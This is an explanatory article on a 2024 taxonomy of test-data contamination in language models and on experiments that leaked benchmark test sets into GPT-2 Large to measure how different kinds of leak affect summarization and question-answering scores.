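# Which Kinds of Test-Data Leakage Inflate Benchmark Scores: The GPT-2 Experiments of Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley

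## What counts as leaked test data, and what kinds are there?

Data contamination is the leakage of test material into a language model's training data. Because a contaminated model may have already seen the answers, its score can overstate how well it would do on new questions. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) classified the forms such a leak can take. They then deliberately leaked test sets into GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, and measured how several kinds of leak affected its scores in summarization and question answering. Contamination is still a problem. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had given up a widely used set of 500 programming problems, partly because every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems and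 solutions in training.

### Benchmarks, training and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks. Each task has an input, such as a news article or a passage with a question, and a reference answer. A program grades the model by comparing its output with the reference answer. Benchmark builders usually divide the tasks into training, development and test splits. Developers may train on the training split and adjust their methods on the development split, but they should keep the test split for the final grade. For example, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles, with 80% of the articles in the training split and 10% in each of the other two.

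Test data can leak into a language model at each stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, much of it from the web, where test sets also circulate. Continued pretraining is more of the same next-word training, on new text, for a model that has already been trained but not yet fine-tuned. Fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of one task. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) say they think leaks are much rarer in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because researchers normally document their fine-tuning data. They also describe a later stage, in which companies retrain chatbots on what users type, including benchmark items entered by researchers. Palavalli and colleagues built their taxonomy for pretraining.

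Four scores recur in the experiments. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words by taking the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer). If the reference is "gravity" and the model answers "force of gravity", exact match is 0, precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. ROUGE compares a summary with a reference summary by the single words, word pairs or longest word sequence they have in common. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is based on the share of the output's short word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. All four are higher when the output uses the reference's wording, so a model that has memorized a reference summary will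 score higher than one that writes an equally good summary in other words.

### A definition by information

Researchers have no agreed definition of contamination, according to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025). *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh and Kocyigit, 2024) describes the concept as easy to understand intuitively but "surprisingly difficult to define precisely". Developers have mostly counted matching strings. Google's PaLM team, for example, considered a test item contaminated if at least 70% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the training data. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) objects that such rules can flag texts that share many phrases but differ in meaning, and can miss simple paraphrases, which share few phrases with the original.

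Palavalli and colleagues define contamination as any leakage that "provides a signal for the correct label" of a test item, where the label is the reference answer. Leakage of even one item counts, however it is worded and whether or not it changes the score. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) argues that researchers should treat contamination as an intervention and measure its causal effect on the score, because a model may train on a test item without any change in its behavior. The two positions fit together reasonably well, since experimenters can use the first definition to decide what to put into the training data, but need an experiment to find out how much it matters.

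The test set *D* is a set of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an input and *y* is its reference answer. The leaked part of the training data is *f*(*D*), where *f* is an operation, or several in a row, applied to the test set. In the simplest case, *f* changes nothing, so *f*(*D*) = *D*. This happens, for example, when a web crawler picks up a file with every test item and its answer. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley call this verbatim contamination.

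Everything else in the taxonomy is a way for *f*(*D*) to differ from *D*. At the dataset level, *f* leaves each pair intact and changes only which pairs leak, or what stands between them. At the instance level, *f* alters the pairs themselves, one at a time. (Strictly speaking, altering every pair is also an operation on the whole dataset, as the authors concede in a footnote. They separate the levels for convenience.)

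### Five operations on one item

The table illustrates the two dataset-level operations, selection and distribution, and the three instance-level ones with an invented test item in the style of SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations with summaries. In the chat, Mara asks Tom to collect a birthday cake at five, Tom says he is at work until six, and Lena offers to go. The reference summary is "Lena will collect the cake because Tom has to work late."

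| Kind of leak | What the operation does | What the training data contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Keeps some pairs and drops others | The chat and its summary, unchanged, but not every other item from the test set |
| Distribution | Puts unrelated documents between the pairs | The chat and its summary, unchanged, between a recipe and a football report |
| Masking | Removes some or all of the input | Only the sentence "Lena will collect the cake because Tom has to work late." |
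| Noising | Changes the surface form of the pair | The chat, with the summary "Tom is stuck at work, so Lena is getting the cake." |
| Augmenting | Adds text to the pair | The chat and its summary, along with three wrong summaries as answer options |

Selection, where only part of the test set leaks, can happen because a benchmark draws on several websites and the crawler visited only one, because part of the test set is newer than the crawl, or because a cleaning step caught some copies and missed others. Distribution, where leaked items are scattered through the training data, happens when developers shuffle their documents or when the test items came from separate web pages. Scattered items are harder to detect because, as Palavalli and colleagues point out, most search methods find a leak only where several test items appear close together.

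Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley apply the category of masking mainly to tasks in which the model generates text, and to classification only where the labels mean something by themselves. A summary is meaningful without its chat, so a model that has learned the sentence about Lena and the cake has learned most of what it has to produce on the test. Sentiment labels such as "positive, negative, positive" tell a model almost nothing without the reviews. Deleting the wrong options from a multiple-choice question is also masking.

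Noising is the broadest of the five kinds. It includes paraphrasing the input or the answer, putting the summary before the chat, and replacing the "gold" reference answer with a "silver" one, which is typically written by a machine. Augmenting and distribution both add text, but augmenting adds it inside an item, as an extra paragraph in the passage or a set of distractors, while distribution adds it between items.

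Real leaks can combine these kinds. Suppose half of the test set leaks in paraphrase, without the chats, scattered over a thousand web pages. The cake item might then survive only as a single line about Lena fetching a cake for a colleague on a late shift. That line still indicates the correct answer, so it counts as contamination under the definition, but a search for long shared phrases won't find it. Statistical detectors also have trouble with such leaks. MIN-K% PROB uses a model's word probabilities to judge whether the model trained on a given text. Palavalli and colleagues write that it may catch distributed or masked leaks but fails on noised ones, because noising changes the word sequence the method depends on.

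### What the authors leave out

Many things can raise test scores without exposing a model to test answers, and Palavalli and colleagues do not count three of them as leakage. One is language understanding, such as the grasp of "positive" and "negative" that a model gains in pretraining and that helps it with sentiment analysis. Another is prior task understanding, the skill a model gains from the benchmark's training split or from related datasets. A result that relies on this skill may not count as "zero-shot" (obtained without any training on the task), but the model still has not seen the test items.

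The remaining exclusion, which is contested, covers training data that contain the test inputs without the answers. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley call this transductive learning, an older term from statistical learning theory for training that includes the unlabeled test set. They expect it to raise scores by getting the model used to the kind of text in the test, much as training on text from the training split does. They still "generally" do not count it as leakage, because the inputs give no signal for the answers. They make an exception for tests that aren't divided into inputs and answers, such as measuring how well a model predicts a set of sentences.

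So the line does not run between exposure that raises scores and exposure that leaves them alone, since all three of the excluded phenomena can raise them. An experimenter who wants to know what leaked answers do therefore has to separate their effect from that of mere practice on similar material, and the authors trained control models on other items from the same datasets for this purpose. (Cheng and colleagues repeat the three exclusions correctly, but they present the taxonomy as one for code generation, which is a mistake.)

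### Do inputs without answers count?

Sainz and colleagues had defined contamination more broadly a year earlier. Their definition includes guideline contamination, in which the model has seen the instructions that human annotators followed; raw text contamination, in which it has seen the unannotated source text; and annotation contamination, in which it has seen the labels. They rank exposure to the test split's labels as the most harmful and say that it completely invalidates the experiment. Palavalli and colleagues classify guideline contamination as prior task understanding and raw text contamination as transductive learning, and they count only annotation contamination as contamination.

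The mapping is only rough. Sainz and colleagues count the labels of the training and development splits as annotation contamination, but under the later definition those belong to prior task understanding. Their example of raw text contamination, MultiCoNER 2, also fits badly. It is a test of finding names in text, built from Wikipedia pages and their links. If a model was trained on those pages with the link markup, its training data showed where many of the names begin and end, which is part of the answer. Because this is a signal for the correct label, it counts as contamination under a strict reading of the 2024 definition.

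Other researchers also count inputs alone as leaked test data. Jiang and colleagues distinguish "text contamination", where the training data contains only the input texts, from "ground-truth contamination", where it also contains the prompts and answers. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same distinction between input contamination and input-and-label contamination, and credits it to Dodge and colleagues (2021).

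The choice of definition can decide whether a benchmark counts as leaked, as it does for GPT-3 and SQuAD 2, a later version of SQuAD. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers searched the model's training data for 13-word sequences from each benchmark. They flagged more than 90% of the items in SQuAD 2 and in two other reading tests. They then inspected overlaps by hand, and in every case they found the source passage in the training data but not the question and answer. They concluded that the model gained "only background information", and kept the results. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) reports that GPT-3 showed significant memorization of SQuAD 2, but it tested only the passages because it had no clean questions and answers for comparison. Both findings can be true, because GPT-3 had seen the passages. SQuAD 2 is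 almost wholly contaminated if seeing the passage counts as leakage, but clean, as far as anyone checked, if the question and answer must also be in the training data.

The narrower usage usefully separates the worst case from the milder one, but it does not mean that inputs-only leaks are harmless. That would have to be measured, and Palavalli and colleagues did not test it.

### Hard cases

SQuAD is a difficult case for the idea that inputs hold no answers, because every answer in it is a span, a stretch of words copied from the passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues give the example of a passage on precipitation, with a question about what causes it to fall and the answer "gravity". If the passage leaks, so does the word "gravity". The exclusion still holds up fairly well, because the passage alone does not show which of its many spans answers which question. The model also gets the same passage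 at test time, so the leak gives it little extra information.

It holds up less well for the Children's Book Test, the other question-answering dataset in the GPT-2 experiments. The model reads 20 sentences from a children's book and fills in a missing word in the next one. The book itself includes that word, so training a model on the book gives it every answer in context, even if nobody copied a line from the benchmark. OpenAI's researchers evidently saw the difference, because in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* they kept their SQuAD 2 results but withheld those for the Children's Book Test after finding it almost entirely in the training data.

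The definition is also hard to apply to closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory. An encyclopedia article that states a fact signals the answer to a question about that fact. But the test is meant to measure how well a model learns facts from such articles, and Palavalli and colleagues treat knowledge from training as essential to the task. Their definition therefore depends largely on the word "leakage", which they leave undefined.

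The definition is surprisingly strict for book summaries. If the test asks for a summary of a novel, a different correct summary of that novel in the training data counts as contamination, classed as noising, even if its writer had never heard of the benchmark or published it years before the benchmark existed. The text of the novel would not count, because it is only the input. Contamination is therefore close to unavoidable for any well-known book, since readers post summaries everywhere. Counting these summaries is consistent, because a model can learn from them what a good answer contains. It is less clear how much they help under ROUGE, which measures overlap with the reference's own words.

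The boundaries between the kinds are also loose. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley call one experimental setting "reformatted" in both of their tasks. In summarization it means putting the summary before the document, which they class as noising. On SQuAD it means adding three wrong answer options, which is augmenting, and on the Children's Book Test it means removing the wrong options, which is masking. A score for "reformatted" leakage on one dataset can therefore be checked against a score on another only if both used the same operation.

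## How did the experiments separate leaked test items from extra training?

To isolate the effect of the leaked answers, Palavalli and colleagues compared each contaminated model with an in-domain control, a model that received the same extra training but on other items from the same dataset.

### From GPT-2's weights to a test score

Every run started from OpenAI's released GPT-2 Large weights, which the team loaded into nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's program for training models of this type. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes four sizes of GPT-2. Large is the second biggest, with 762 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and can process up to 1,024 tokens, or word pieces, at a time. OpenAI originally trained it on WebText, a collection of about 8 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to.

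For summarization, the team used XSum (news articles with one-sentence summaries), SAMSum (chats) and CNN/Daily Mail (news articles with longer summaries). For question answering they used SQuAD and the Children's Book Test. They divided each dataset into three splits of equal size, called train, in-domain and test. They then made and graded each contaminated model in four steps:

1. They continued GPT-2's pretraining on the test split, altered according to the kind of leak, together with 10,000 samples of WebText. The model read blocks of 1,024 tokens, one block at a time.
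2. They fine-tuned the model on the clean train split, one example at a time.
3. They tested it on the test split at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always picks the most probable next token, so that the same prompt gives the same output. They cut off answers at 200 tokens.
4. They repeated the procedure for three random shuffles of the data, and reported the mean score and its standard deviation.

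The WebText samples partly offset recency bias, the tendency of the latest training text to influence a model most.

The in-domain control followed the same steps, but step 1 used the in-domain split instead of the test split. Each kind of leak had its own control. For example, if the leaked test items had summaries by GPT-3.5, so did the control's items.

### The settings

The team tested five kinds of leak in summarization and six in question answering.

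| Setting | Leaked text in summarization | Leaked text in question answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VERBATIM | The test split, unchanged | The test split, unchanged |
| DISTRIBUTION | Unchanged items, scattered among WebText documents | Unchanged items, scattered among WebText documents |
| MASKED | Summaries without the documents | Questions and answers without the passages |
| NOISED | Documents with summaries by GPT-3.5 | Passages and questions with answers by GPT-3.5 |
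| REFORMATTED | Summary first, then the document | SQuAD with three wrong options per question; Children's Book Test without its wrong options |
| AUGMENTED | Not tested | Passages with extra text by GPT-3.5 |

The same operation can change a lot in one task and very little in another. In one SAMSum example, the reference summary is "Anita is at Bologna station." The GPT-3.5 version is about four times as long and adds that Anita is reassuring two friends. In the SQuAD example, GPT-3.5 only shortens "The Bey Hive" to "Bey Hive". Its answers were identical to the references 74.56% of the time for SQuAD and 77.21% of the time for the Children's Book Test, so about three quarters of the answers in a NOISED question-answering leak were the unchanged reference answers.

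Three other settings serve as reference points. ZERO-SHOT is the original GPT-2 Large, given a simple instruction and no further training. BASELINE is the same model fine-tuned on the clean train split. CHEATING is the model fine-tuned on the test split, which Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley call an extreme form of contamination.

ZERO-SHOT scored about 1% exact match on both question-answering datasets, but that is a poor measure of what GPT-2 could do. On the Children's Book Test, Radford and colleagues reported 93.45% for common nouns and 88.0% for names with a model of the same size and no task training. They computed the probability of each of the ten answer options and took the highest, whereas in the contamination experiments the model had to write out the answer itself. So part of what the model learns from any training on these datasets is probably how to answer in the expected form,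 which it can learn from items that aren't in the test.

### Why beating BASELINE is not enough

BASELINE gets no continued pretraining. A contaminated model that beats it may have gained from the additional training, from familiar material, or from the test items. The in-domain control has the first two advantages but not the third. The exact-match scores for the VERBATIM leak of SQuAD show how much this matters:

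| Model | Text in continued pretraining | Exact match (mean ± standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BASELINE | None | 41.76 ± 1.01 |
| In-domain control | In-domain split and WebText | 52.44 ± 0.89 |
| VERBATIM | Test split and WebText | 53.38 ± 0.94 |

VERBATIM beats BASELINE by 11.62 points. The control, which never saw a test item, beats BASELINE by 10.68 points, or 92% as much, so only 0.94 points can be attributed to the test items. Without the control, the full 11.62 points would look like severe inflation.

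The control's large gain has several plausible causes. Because the splits are equal in size, the control was trained on twice as many answered SQuAD questions as BASELINE. It was also trained on more Wikipedia text, which may have been fairly new to it, since Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia documents from WebText. The experiments can't show how much of the 10.68-point gain came from each cause, because that would require another control with continued pretraining on WebText alone, which the team did not train.

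Some of the remaining 0.94 points could come from training on the test passages rather than on the questions and answers, because the VERBATIM leak includes all three.

### Could the remaining 0.94 points be chance?

Scores vary from run to run, so two averages of three runs will differ a little even if the leak has no effect. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley mostly judge differences by whether they exceed one standard deviation. The SQuAD remainder of 0.94 is borderline by that rule, because it equals the standard deviation of VERBATIM and is slightly more than that of the control.

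A standard deviation describes the spread of single runs. To judge a difference between two averages, the better measure is the standard error of the difference. The following is a calculation from the published table, not a test that the authors ran. With standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and three runs on each side,

standard error = √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / 3) = √((0.94² + 0.89²) / 3) ≈ 0.75.

The remainder is about 1.3 standard errors from zero, so it could easily be due to chance. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors to each side, from roughly −1.1 to 3.0 points. The data are compatible with no effect and also with a gain of three points, which would matter on a leaderboard. The control's 10.68-point lead over BASELINE, by contrast, is nearly 14 standard errors.

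By the same arithmetic, a rough rule for the other results is that when two settings have similar standard deviations, their averages must differ by about 2.3 standard deviations, not just one, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For exact match on SQuAD, that is a little over two points.

This calculation assumes that the runs were independent, but there are signs that they were not. ZERO-SHOT involves no training, and temperature zero removes randomness from its answers, yet its standard deviation on SQuAD is 0.11, possibly because each shuffle also changed which items were in the test split. The standard deviations are also unusually similar. For exact match on SQuAD, all 14 trained settings have standard deviations between 0.85 and 1.01, whereas those from three independent runs often differ by a factor of two or more. A source of variation common to all settings, such as an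 easier or harder test split, would help explain this. If so, VERBATIM should be compared with its control within each shuffle, and the true uncertainty could be smaller than 0.75. The published tables don't include the individual run scores needed to check this.

### Missing details

The paper appeared as a preprint in July 2024 and a month later in the proceedings of *The First Data Contamination Workshop*. The published version still does not report the size of the splits, the number of passes over the leaked text, the learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights), or whether all questions about one passage stayed in the same split.

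How Palavalli's team split the data affects what the control means on SQuAD. Rajpurkar and colleagues originally kept each Wikipedia article, with its roughly 200 questions, within one split. If Palavalli's team instead assigned questions to splits at random, nearly every article in the test would also have appeared in the in-domain split, often with the same passages. The control model would then have been trained on much of the test's source text, and the 0.94 points would mostly reflect the leaked questions and answers. If the team split by article, the 0.94 points would also include any benefit from having seen the passages.

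The number of passes matters because models memorize text better when they see it repeatedly. Training seems to have been light, since the CHEATING model was fine-tuned on the test questions and their answers and still got only 55.73% of them exactly right. Many more passes would probably have raised its score a lot. The small gap between VERBATIM and its control may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a test set that appears on the web in hundreds of copies.

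Block length could also have weakened some of the summarization leaks. A long news article can fill most or all of a 1,024-token block, in which case the model may have read the summary in a separate block, without the article.

### Are the results a lower bound?

Palavalli and colleagues call their results "a conservative estimate or lower bound" on the effects of contamination. They reason that the original weights may already be contaminated, since OpenAI never made GPT-2's training corpus public. If GPT-2's original training had included the test items, BASELINE and the control would have benefited too, and the gap between them and the contaminated model would be smaller.

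The reasoning is sound, but how much it matters depends on the dataset. There is some evidence of earlier exposure for the Children's Book Test, because Radford and colleagues found one of the test set's books, *The Jungle Book*, in WebText and therefore reported scores on the validation set instead. Earlier exposure is very unlikely for SAMSum, which came out in 2019, because the WebText they used has no links from after December 2017. It is also less likely for SQuAD because they removed Wikipedia from WebText, although copies of the passages on other sites could have remained.

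Other features of the design push the estimate up. The leaked items came at the end of pretraining, right before fine-tuning, whereas a real leak could be anywhere in the corpus and the model might have forgotten much of it by the end. The leaked items were also highly concentrated, mixed with only 10,000 WebText samples, compared with the 8 million documents in the original corpus. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley acknowledge in their limitations that the late timing may have introduced recency bias, but they do not reconcile this with the claim of a lower bound.

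The claim can't safely apply to the gain over BASELINE, since on SQuAD nearly all of that gain came without any test items. It is more plausible for the gain over the in-domain control, but earlier contamination would make that estimate too low, late leakage could make it too high, and the experiment doesn't show which error is larger.

The choice of model also adds uncertainty, because GPT-2 Large was small even by the standards of 2020. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley expect larger models to show stronger effects because they memorize more. But the scores come from one small model under one training procedure, and may not be a minimum for language models in general. Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem of the unknown corpus by training their own GPT-2 models from scratch, which let them control everything the models saw.

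## Which kinds of leakage raised GPT-2's scores, and by how much?

Most kinds of leak raised GPT-2's scores above BASELINE, but the in-domain controls usually improved about as much. Leaked test items gave a large advantage over other items from the same dataset only on the Children's Book Test, and part of that advantage may come from unusually weak controls.

### Summarization

The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which are based on the longest word sequence a model's output shares with the reference. Each cell compares a contaminated model with its own control and shows the gain in brackets.

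| Setting | CNN/Daily Mail | SAMSum | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BASELINE | 18.15 | 25.83 | 19.80 |
| VERBATIM | 19.50 vs 18.93 (+0.57) | 26.98 vs 26.39 (+0.59) | 20.08 vs 19.99 (+0.09) |
| DISTRIBUTION | 19.50 vs 18.41 (+1.09) | 26.48 vs 26.32 (+0.16) | 20.12 vs 19.85 (+0.27) |
| NOISED | 19.19 vs 18.85 (+0.34) | 26.50 vs 26.38 (+0.12) | 19.72 vs 19.80 (−0.08) |
| REFORMATTED | 18.88 vs 18.75 (+0.13) | 26.37 vs 26.24 (+0.13) | 19.86 vs 19.04 (+0.82) |
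| MASKED | 18.01 vs 18.24 (−0.23) | 25.77 vs 25.74 (+0.03) | 18.16 vs 18.02 (+0.14) |
| CHEATING | 20.52 | 28.41 | 22.97 |

On SAMSum, VERBATIM beats BASELINE by 1.15 points, and its control, which trained on other chats, beats BASELINE by 0.56. Palavalli and colleagues suggest that the improvement in summarization may come from more in-domain text. That seems right for most of the table. By the same error calculation as for SQuAD, chance is an unlikely explanation only for ROUGE-L gains of at least roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points, and 13 of the 15 gains are smaller than that.

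The exceptions are DISTRIBUTION on CNN/Daily Mail and REFORMATTED on XSum, and both gains also appear on the other ROUGE variants in the paper. Each gain comes from a low control score rather than an unusually high contaminated score. DISTRIBUTION has the same score as VERBATIM on CNN/Daily Mail, but its control is half a point weaker. REFORMATTED on XSum is level with BASELINE, while its control is 0.76 points below BASELINE. The gains may still be real, but nobody has explained why the control scores are low.

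VERBATIM on SAMSum is a less obvious exception. Its ROUGE-L gain of 0.59 could be chance, but its ROUGE-2 score, which counts shared word pairs, was 10.76 against 10.27 for the control, a difference of about four standard errors. Remembered phrasing would probably raise ROUGE-2, so GPT-2 may have retained a little of the leaked summaries' wording.

These gains are small, but so are the improvements that researchers publish. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN/Daily Mail was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, the single-word score. DISTRIBUTION beat its control by 0.87 points, enough to be mistaken for a typical advance, while VERBATIM beat its control by only 0.03. Deutsch and colleagues also found that ROUGE-1 differences below 0.5 have almost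 no correlation with how people rank the same systems, so a leak with an effect that small could change a leaderboard without a visible difference in the summaries.

NOISED did not raise GPT-2's scores on XSum, largely because of how the dataset was built. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) explain in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* that XSum's builders removed the first sentence of each news article and used it as the reference summary. A summarizer that sees only the rest of the article has trouble reproducing that sentence, however good its summary. The GPT-3.5 summaries used as leaked answers scored 16.60 on ROUGE-L, below the 19.80 that GPT-2 already reached after ordinary fine-tuning. A lower ROUGE-L score does not necessarily mean that readers will like a summary less. Goyal and colleagues found that people strongly preferred summaries by an earlier GPT-3 model to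 those of fine-tuned systems, although the GPT-3 summaries scored about seven points lower on ROUGE-L.

On CNN/Daily Mail, by contrast, GPT-3.5's summaries matched the references well, and NOISED had the highest ROUGE-1 score of the five leaks, 31.31, compared with 31.16 for its control. GPT-2 seems to have learned a way of summarizing that scores well on ROUGE, and it could learn this from GPT-3.5's summaries of any articles, including ones outside the test set.

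### Question answering

The gains and losses are much larger in question answering. This table gives exact match.

| Setting | SQuAD | Children's Book Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BASELINE | 41.76 | 19.41 |
| VERBATIM | 53.38 vs 52.44 (+0.94) | 52.06 vs 44.19 (+7.87) |
| DISTRIBUTION | 52.76 vs 51.90 (+0.86) | 50.82 vs 42.85 (+7.97) |
| NOISED | 52.72 vs 50.63 (+2.09) | 49.59 vs 49.02 (+0.57) |
| AUGMENTED | 53.58 vs 52.94 (+0.64) | 49.09 vs 50.46 (−1.37) |
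| REFORMATTED | 48.08 vs 51.30 (−3.22) | 51.46 vs 50.01 (+1.45) |
| MASKED | 38.77 vs 44.62 (−5.85) | 46.51 vs 40.77 (+5.74) |
| CHEATING | 55.73 | 54.27 |

On SQuAD, the only gain that chance does not easily explain is NOISED's 2.09 points, which barely passes the threshold. The same comparison on F1 gives a gain of 1.05 points, well within chance. NOISED scored slightly lower than VERBATIM, but its gain was larger because its control, trained on GPT-3.5's answers to other questions, scored 1.81 points lower than the control trained on reference answers.

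The two large differences on SQuAD are losses. Models that had seen the test questions with their correct answers, but in multiple-choice form or without the passages, did clearly worse than models that had seen other questions in the same form. MASKED scored three points below BASELINE. This result is hard to explain, and Palavalli and colleagues do not discuss it. Perhaps the model partly remembered the leaked questions and answered from memory instead of reading the passage, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

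On the Children's Book Test, VERBATIM, DISTRIBUTION and MASKED all beat their controls by 5 to 8 points, many times the standard error, so the leaked test items appear to have raised scores. But VERBATIM's control also beat BASELINE, by about three quarters of VERBATIM's own 32.65-point lead.

*The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) gave each question ten candidate words, so random guessing would score 10%. BASELINE scored only 19% on this dataset, about twice that. GPT-2 Large did far better when Radford and colleagues had it rank the candidates, so much of the jump from 19% to more than 40% probably comes from practice in the answer format. Comparing scores with BASELINE therefore greatly exaggerates the effect of any leak.

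### Are the Children's Book Test controls too low?

Among the six controls on the Children's Book Test, NOISED and AUGMENTED unexpectedly scored higher than VERBATIM. The VERBATIM control was trained on unchanged items with correct answers and scored 44.19. The NOISED control was trained on the same kind of items with GPT-3.5's answers, more than a fifth of which differed from the reference, and scored 49.02. The AUGMENTED control had extra text in its passages and scored 50.46. Worse answers and irrelevant padding should not make training more useful by five or six points. This is a reading of the published table, and the paper does not comment on the pattern.

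If the VERBATIM control had scored around 50, like those two, VERBATIM's gain would have been 2 or 3 points instead of 7.87, so the large gap may partly reflect a low control. The control's low score is probably not due to chance across its three runs, because the DISTRIBUTION control, which also trained on unchanged items, scored even lower, at 42.85. Something about the unchanged format seems to have lowered both controls' scores. It may also have affected the contaminated models, in which case the leaked items made up for it and the gain is genuine. The published scores are compatible with either explanation.

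The measured gains could also understate the effect of the leak. Hill and colleagues made 669,343 training questions from 98 books, or nearly 7,000 per book, with an average of 465 words of context each. Without overlap, the passages would total more than three million words per book, so they must overlap heavily. If Palavalli's team put questions from one book into different splits, the controls' training data could have included some of the test sentences with the missing word filled in. That would have raised the controls' scores and reduced the measured gains.

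### Does a matching format explain the pattern?

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley conclude that models do better when the leaked text has the same format as the test. VERBATIM, DISTRIBUTION and NOISED keep the passage, question and answer in nearly the same order as the test, and all three scored above 52 on SQuAD. The score fell to 48.08 when the leaked text included answer options that the test doesn't have, and to 38.77 when it left out the passage. In summarization, MASKED had the lowest ROUGE-L on every dataset, and putting the summary before the document gave a score a little below VERBATIM's each time.

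This describes the contaminated scores fairly well, but it is much less useful for explaining the gains over the controls, because each control trained on text in the same format as its contaminated partner. The MASKED controls also have the lowest scores of their group on all five datasets. Text in an unhelpful format therefore seems to be poor training material whether or not it comes from the test, which is more a finding about training than about leakage. The format also can't explain why REFORMATTED scored below its control on SQuAD, since the control trained on the same unwanted answer options and still scored 51.30, only about a point below the VERBATIM control.

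The Children's Book Test results don't fit this account well. MASKED items look least like the test, yet they raised the score by 5.74 points over the control. This may be because each question is a sentence from the book with a word missing, so a model can memorize the sentence and the missing word without the 20 sentences before it. A SQuAD question without its passage gives the model less to memorize. With REFORMATTED items, which lacked the wrong answer options, GPT-2 still scored 51.46, almost as high as with VERBATIM items.

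The authors suggest a separate explanation for AUGMENTED, which is that GPT-3.5 added relevant text to SQuAD's Wikipedia passages but pointless openings like "once upon a time" to the Children's Book Test, where they helped less. But the AUGMENTED control was trained on text with the same kind of openings and was the best of the six controls on that dataset, so the additions can't have done much harm.

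### Where the text and the tables disagree

Some of the paper's general statements are too broad for its own numbers, and two of them matter for its advice.

Palavalli and colleagues write that MASKED did worse than BASELINE on all three summarization datasets. This is true of ROUGE-L, although the shortfalls on CNN/Daily Mail and SAMSum are only 0.14 and 0.06 points. It is false of ROUGE-1 on those two datasets, where MASKED beat BASELINE by 1.12 and 0.10 points. Only XSum shows a clear loss. Later they say that MASKED generally performs about as well as BASELINE or worse, and call this "good news" because a file of test answers could plausibly leak by accident. On the Children's Book Test, however, MASKED scored 46.51 against BASELINE's 19.41. They add that more research is needed before anyone can dismiss masked leaks.

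The other is about NOISED, which they say scored above BASELINE "in all datasets". On XSum, NOISED scored slightly below BASELINE on ROUGE-1 (26.16 against 26.28) and ROUGE-L, and slightly above it only on ROUGE-2. They themselves note two sections earlier that NOISED failed to surpass BASELINE on XSum.

They also report that NOISED beat its control by more than one standard deviation on several datasets. If a gap that large on one metric is enough to count, those datasets are SQuAD, CNN/Daily Mail and, on F1 only, the Children's Book Test. The most striking gap, 2.32 points on CNN/Daily Mail, may be a misprint. It is in ROUGE-Lsum, a sentence-by-sentence version of ROUGE-L. The NOISED control's ROUGE-Lsum is 4.6 points below its ROUGE-1, compared with 2.4 to 2.9 points for the nine other models with continued pretraining on that dataset. No other metric shows a comparable gap between NOISED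 and its control.

### How much did the models memorize?

CHEATING, the model fine-tuned on the test set itself, had the highest score on every dataset. The difference between its scores and BASELINE's should be almost entirely due to the test items, though the authors don't point this out. The splits are equal in size, so both models were fine-tuned on the same number of items from the same dataset, and neither had any continued pretraining. CHEATING scored higher by 13.97 points on SQuAD, 34.86 points on the Children's Book Test, and between 2.4 and 3.2 points of ROUGE-L in summarization. Test items could therefore raise GPT-2's scores a great deal when it trained on them last.

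Even so, CHEATING scored only 55.73% on SQuAD, which suggests that none of these models memorized much and that the small gains in the other settings result from light exposure. Heavier exposure can raise scores much more. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on a set of mathematics problems. Scores stayed near the uncontaminated level with up to 10 copies of the test set, but reached the ceiling with about 100.

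### Should developers look for noised and scattered test data?

Palavalli and colleagues recommend that developers who clean training data give priority to finding noised test items and also check carefully for test items scattered among other documents. They argue that removing complete copies of a test set is not enough, because fragments and noised versions can also raise scores.

The results support the advice on scattered items fairly well. DISTRIBUTION beat its control on all five datasets, clearly on two of them, and scored within about 1.25 points of VERBATIM on each. Breaking up a leaked test set did not make it harmless, though the test items were only mildly diluted compared with those in a real training corpus.

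The evidence that leaking noised items raises scores is weak. NOISED beat BASELINE on four datasets, but so did its controls. Its only gain over a control that is distinguishable from chance was 2.09 points on SQuAD, where most of the leaked answers were identical to the reference answers. The experiments changed only the answers, so an ordinary search for long shared phrases would have found the leaked articles, passages and questions. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley are concerned that current methods generally miss noised leaks, but they did not test leaks with reworded inputs, which are the kind that would escape such a search.

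The warning about fragments is plausible, but the study did not test it, because every leak contained the whole test split. Going by gains over the controls, developers who care about tests like the Children's Book Test would have more reason to look for masked items, which raised scores on that test by 5.74 points, than for noised ones, which raised them by 0.57.

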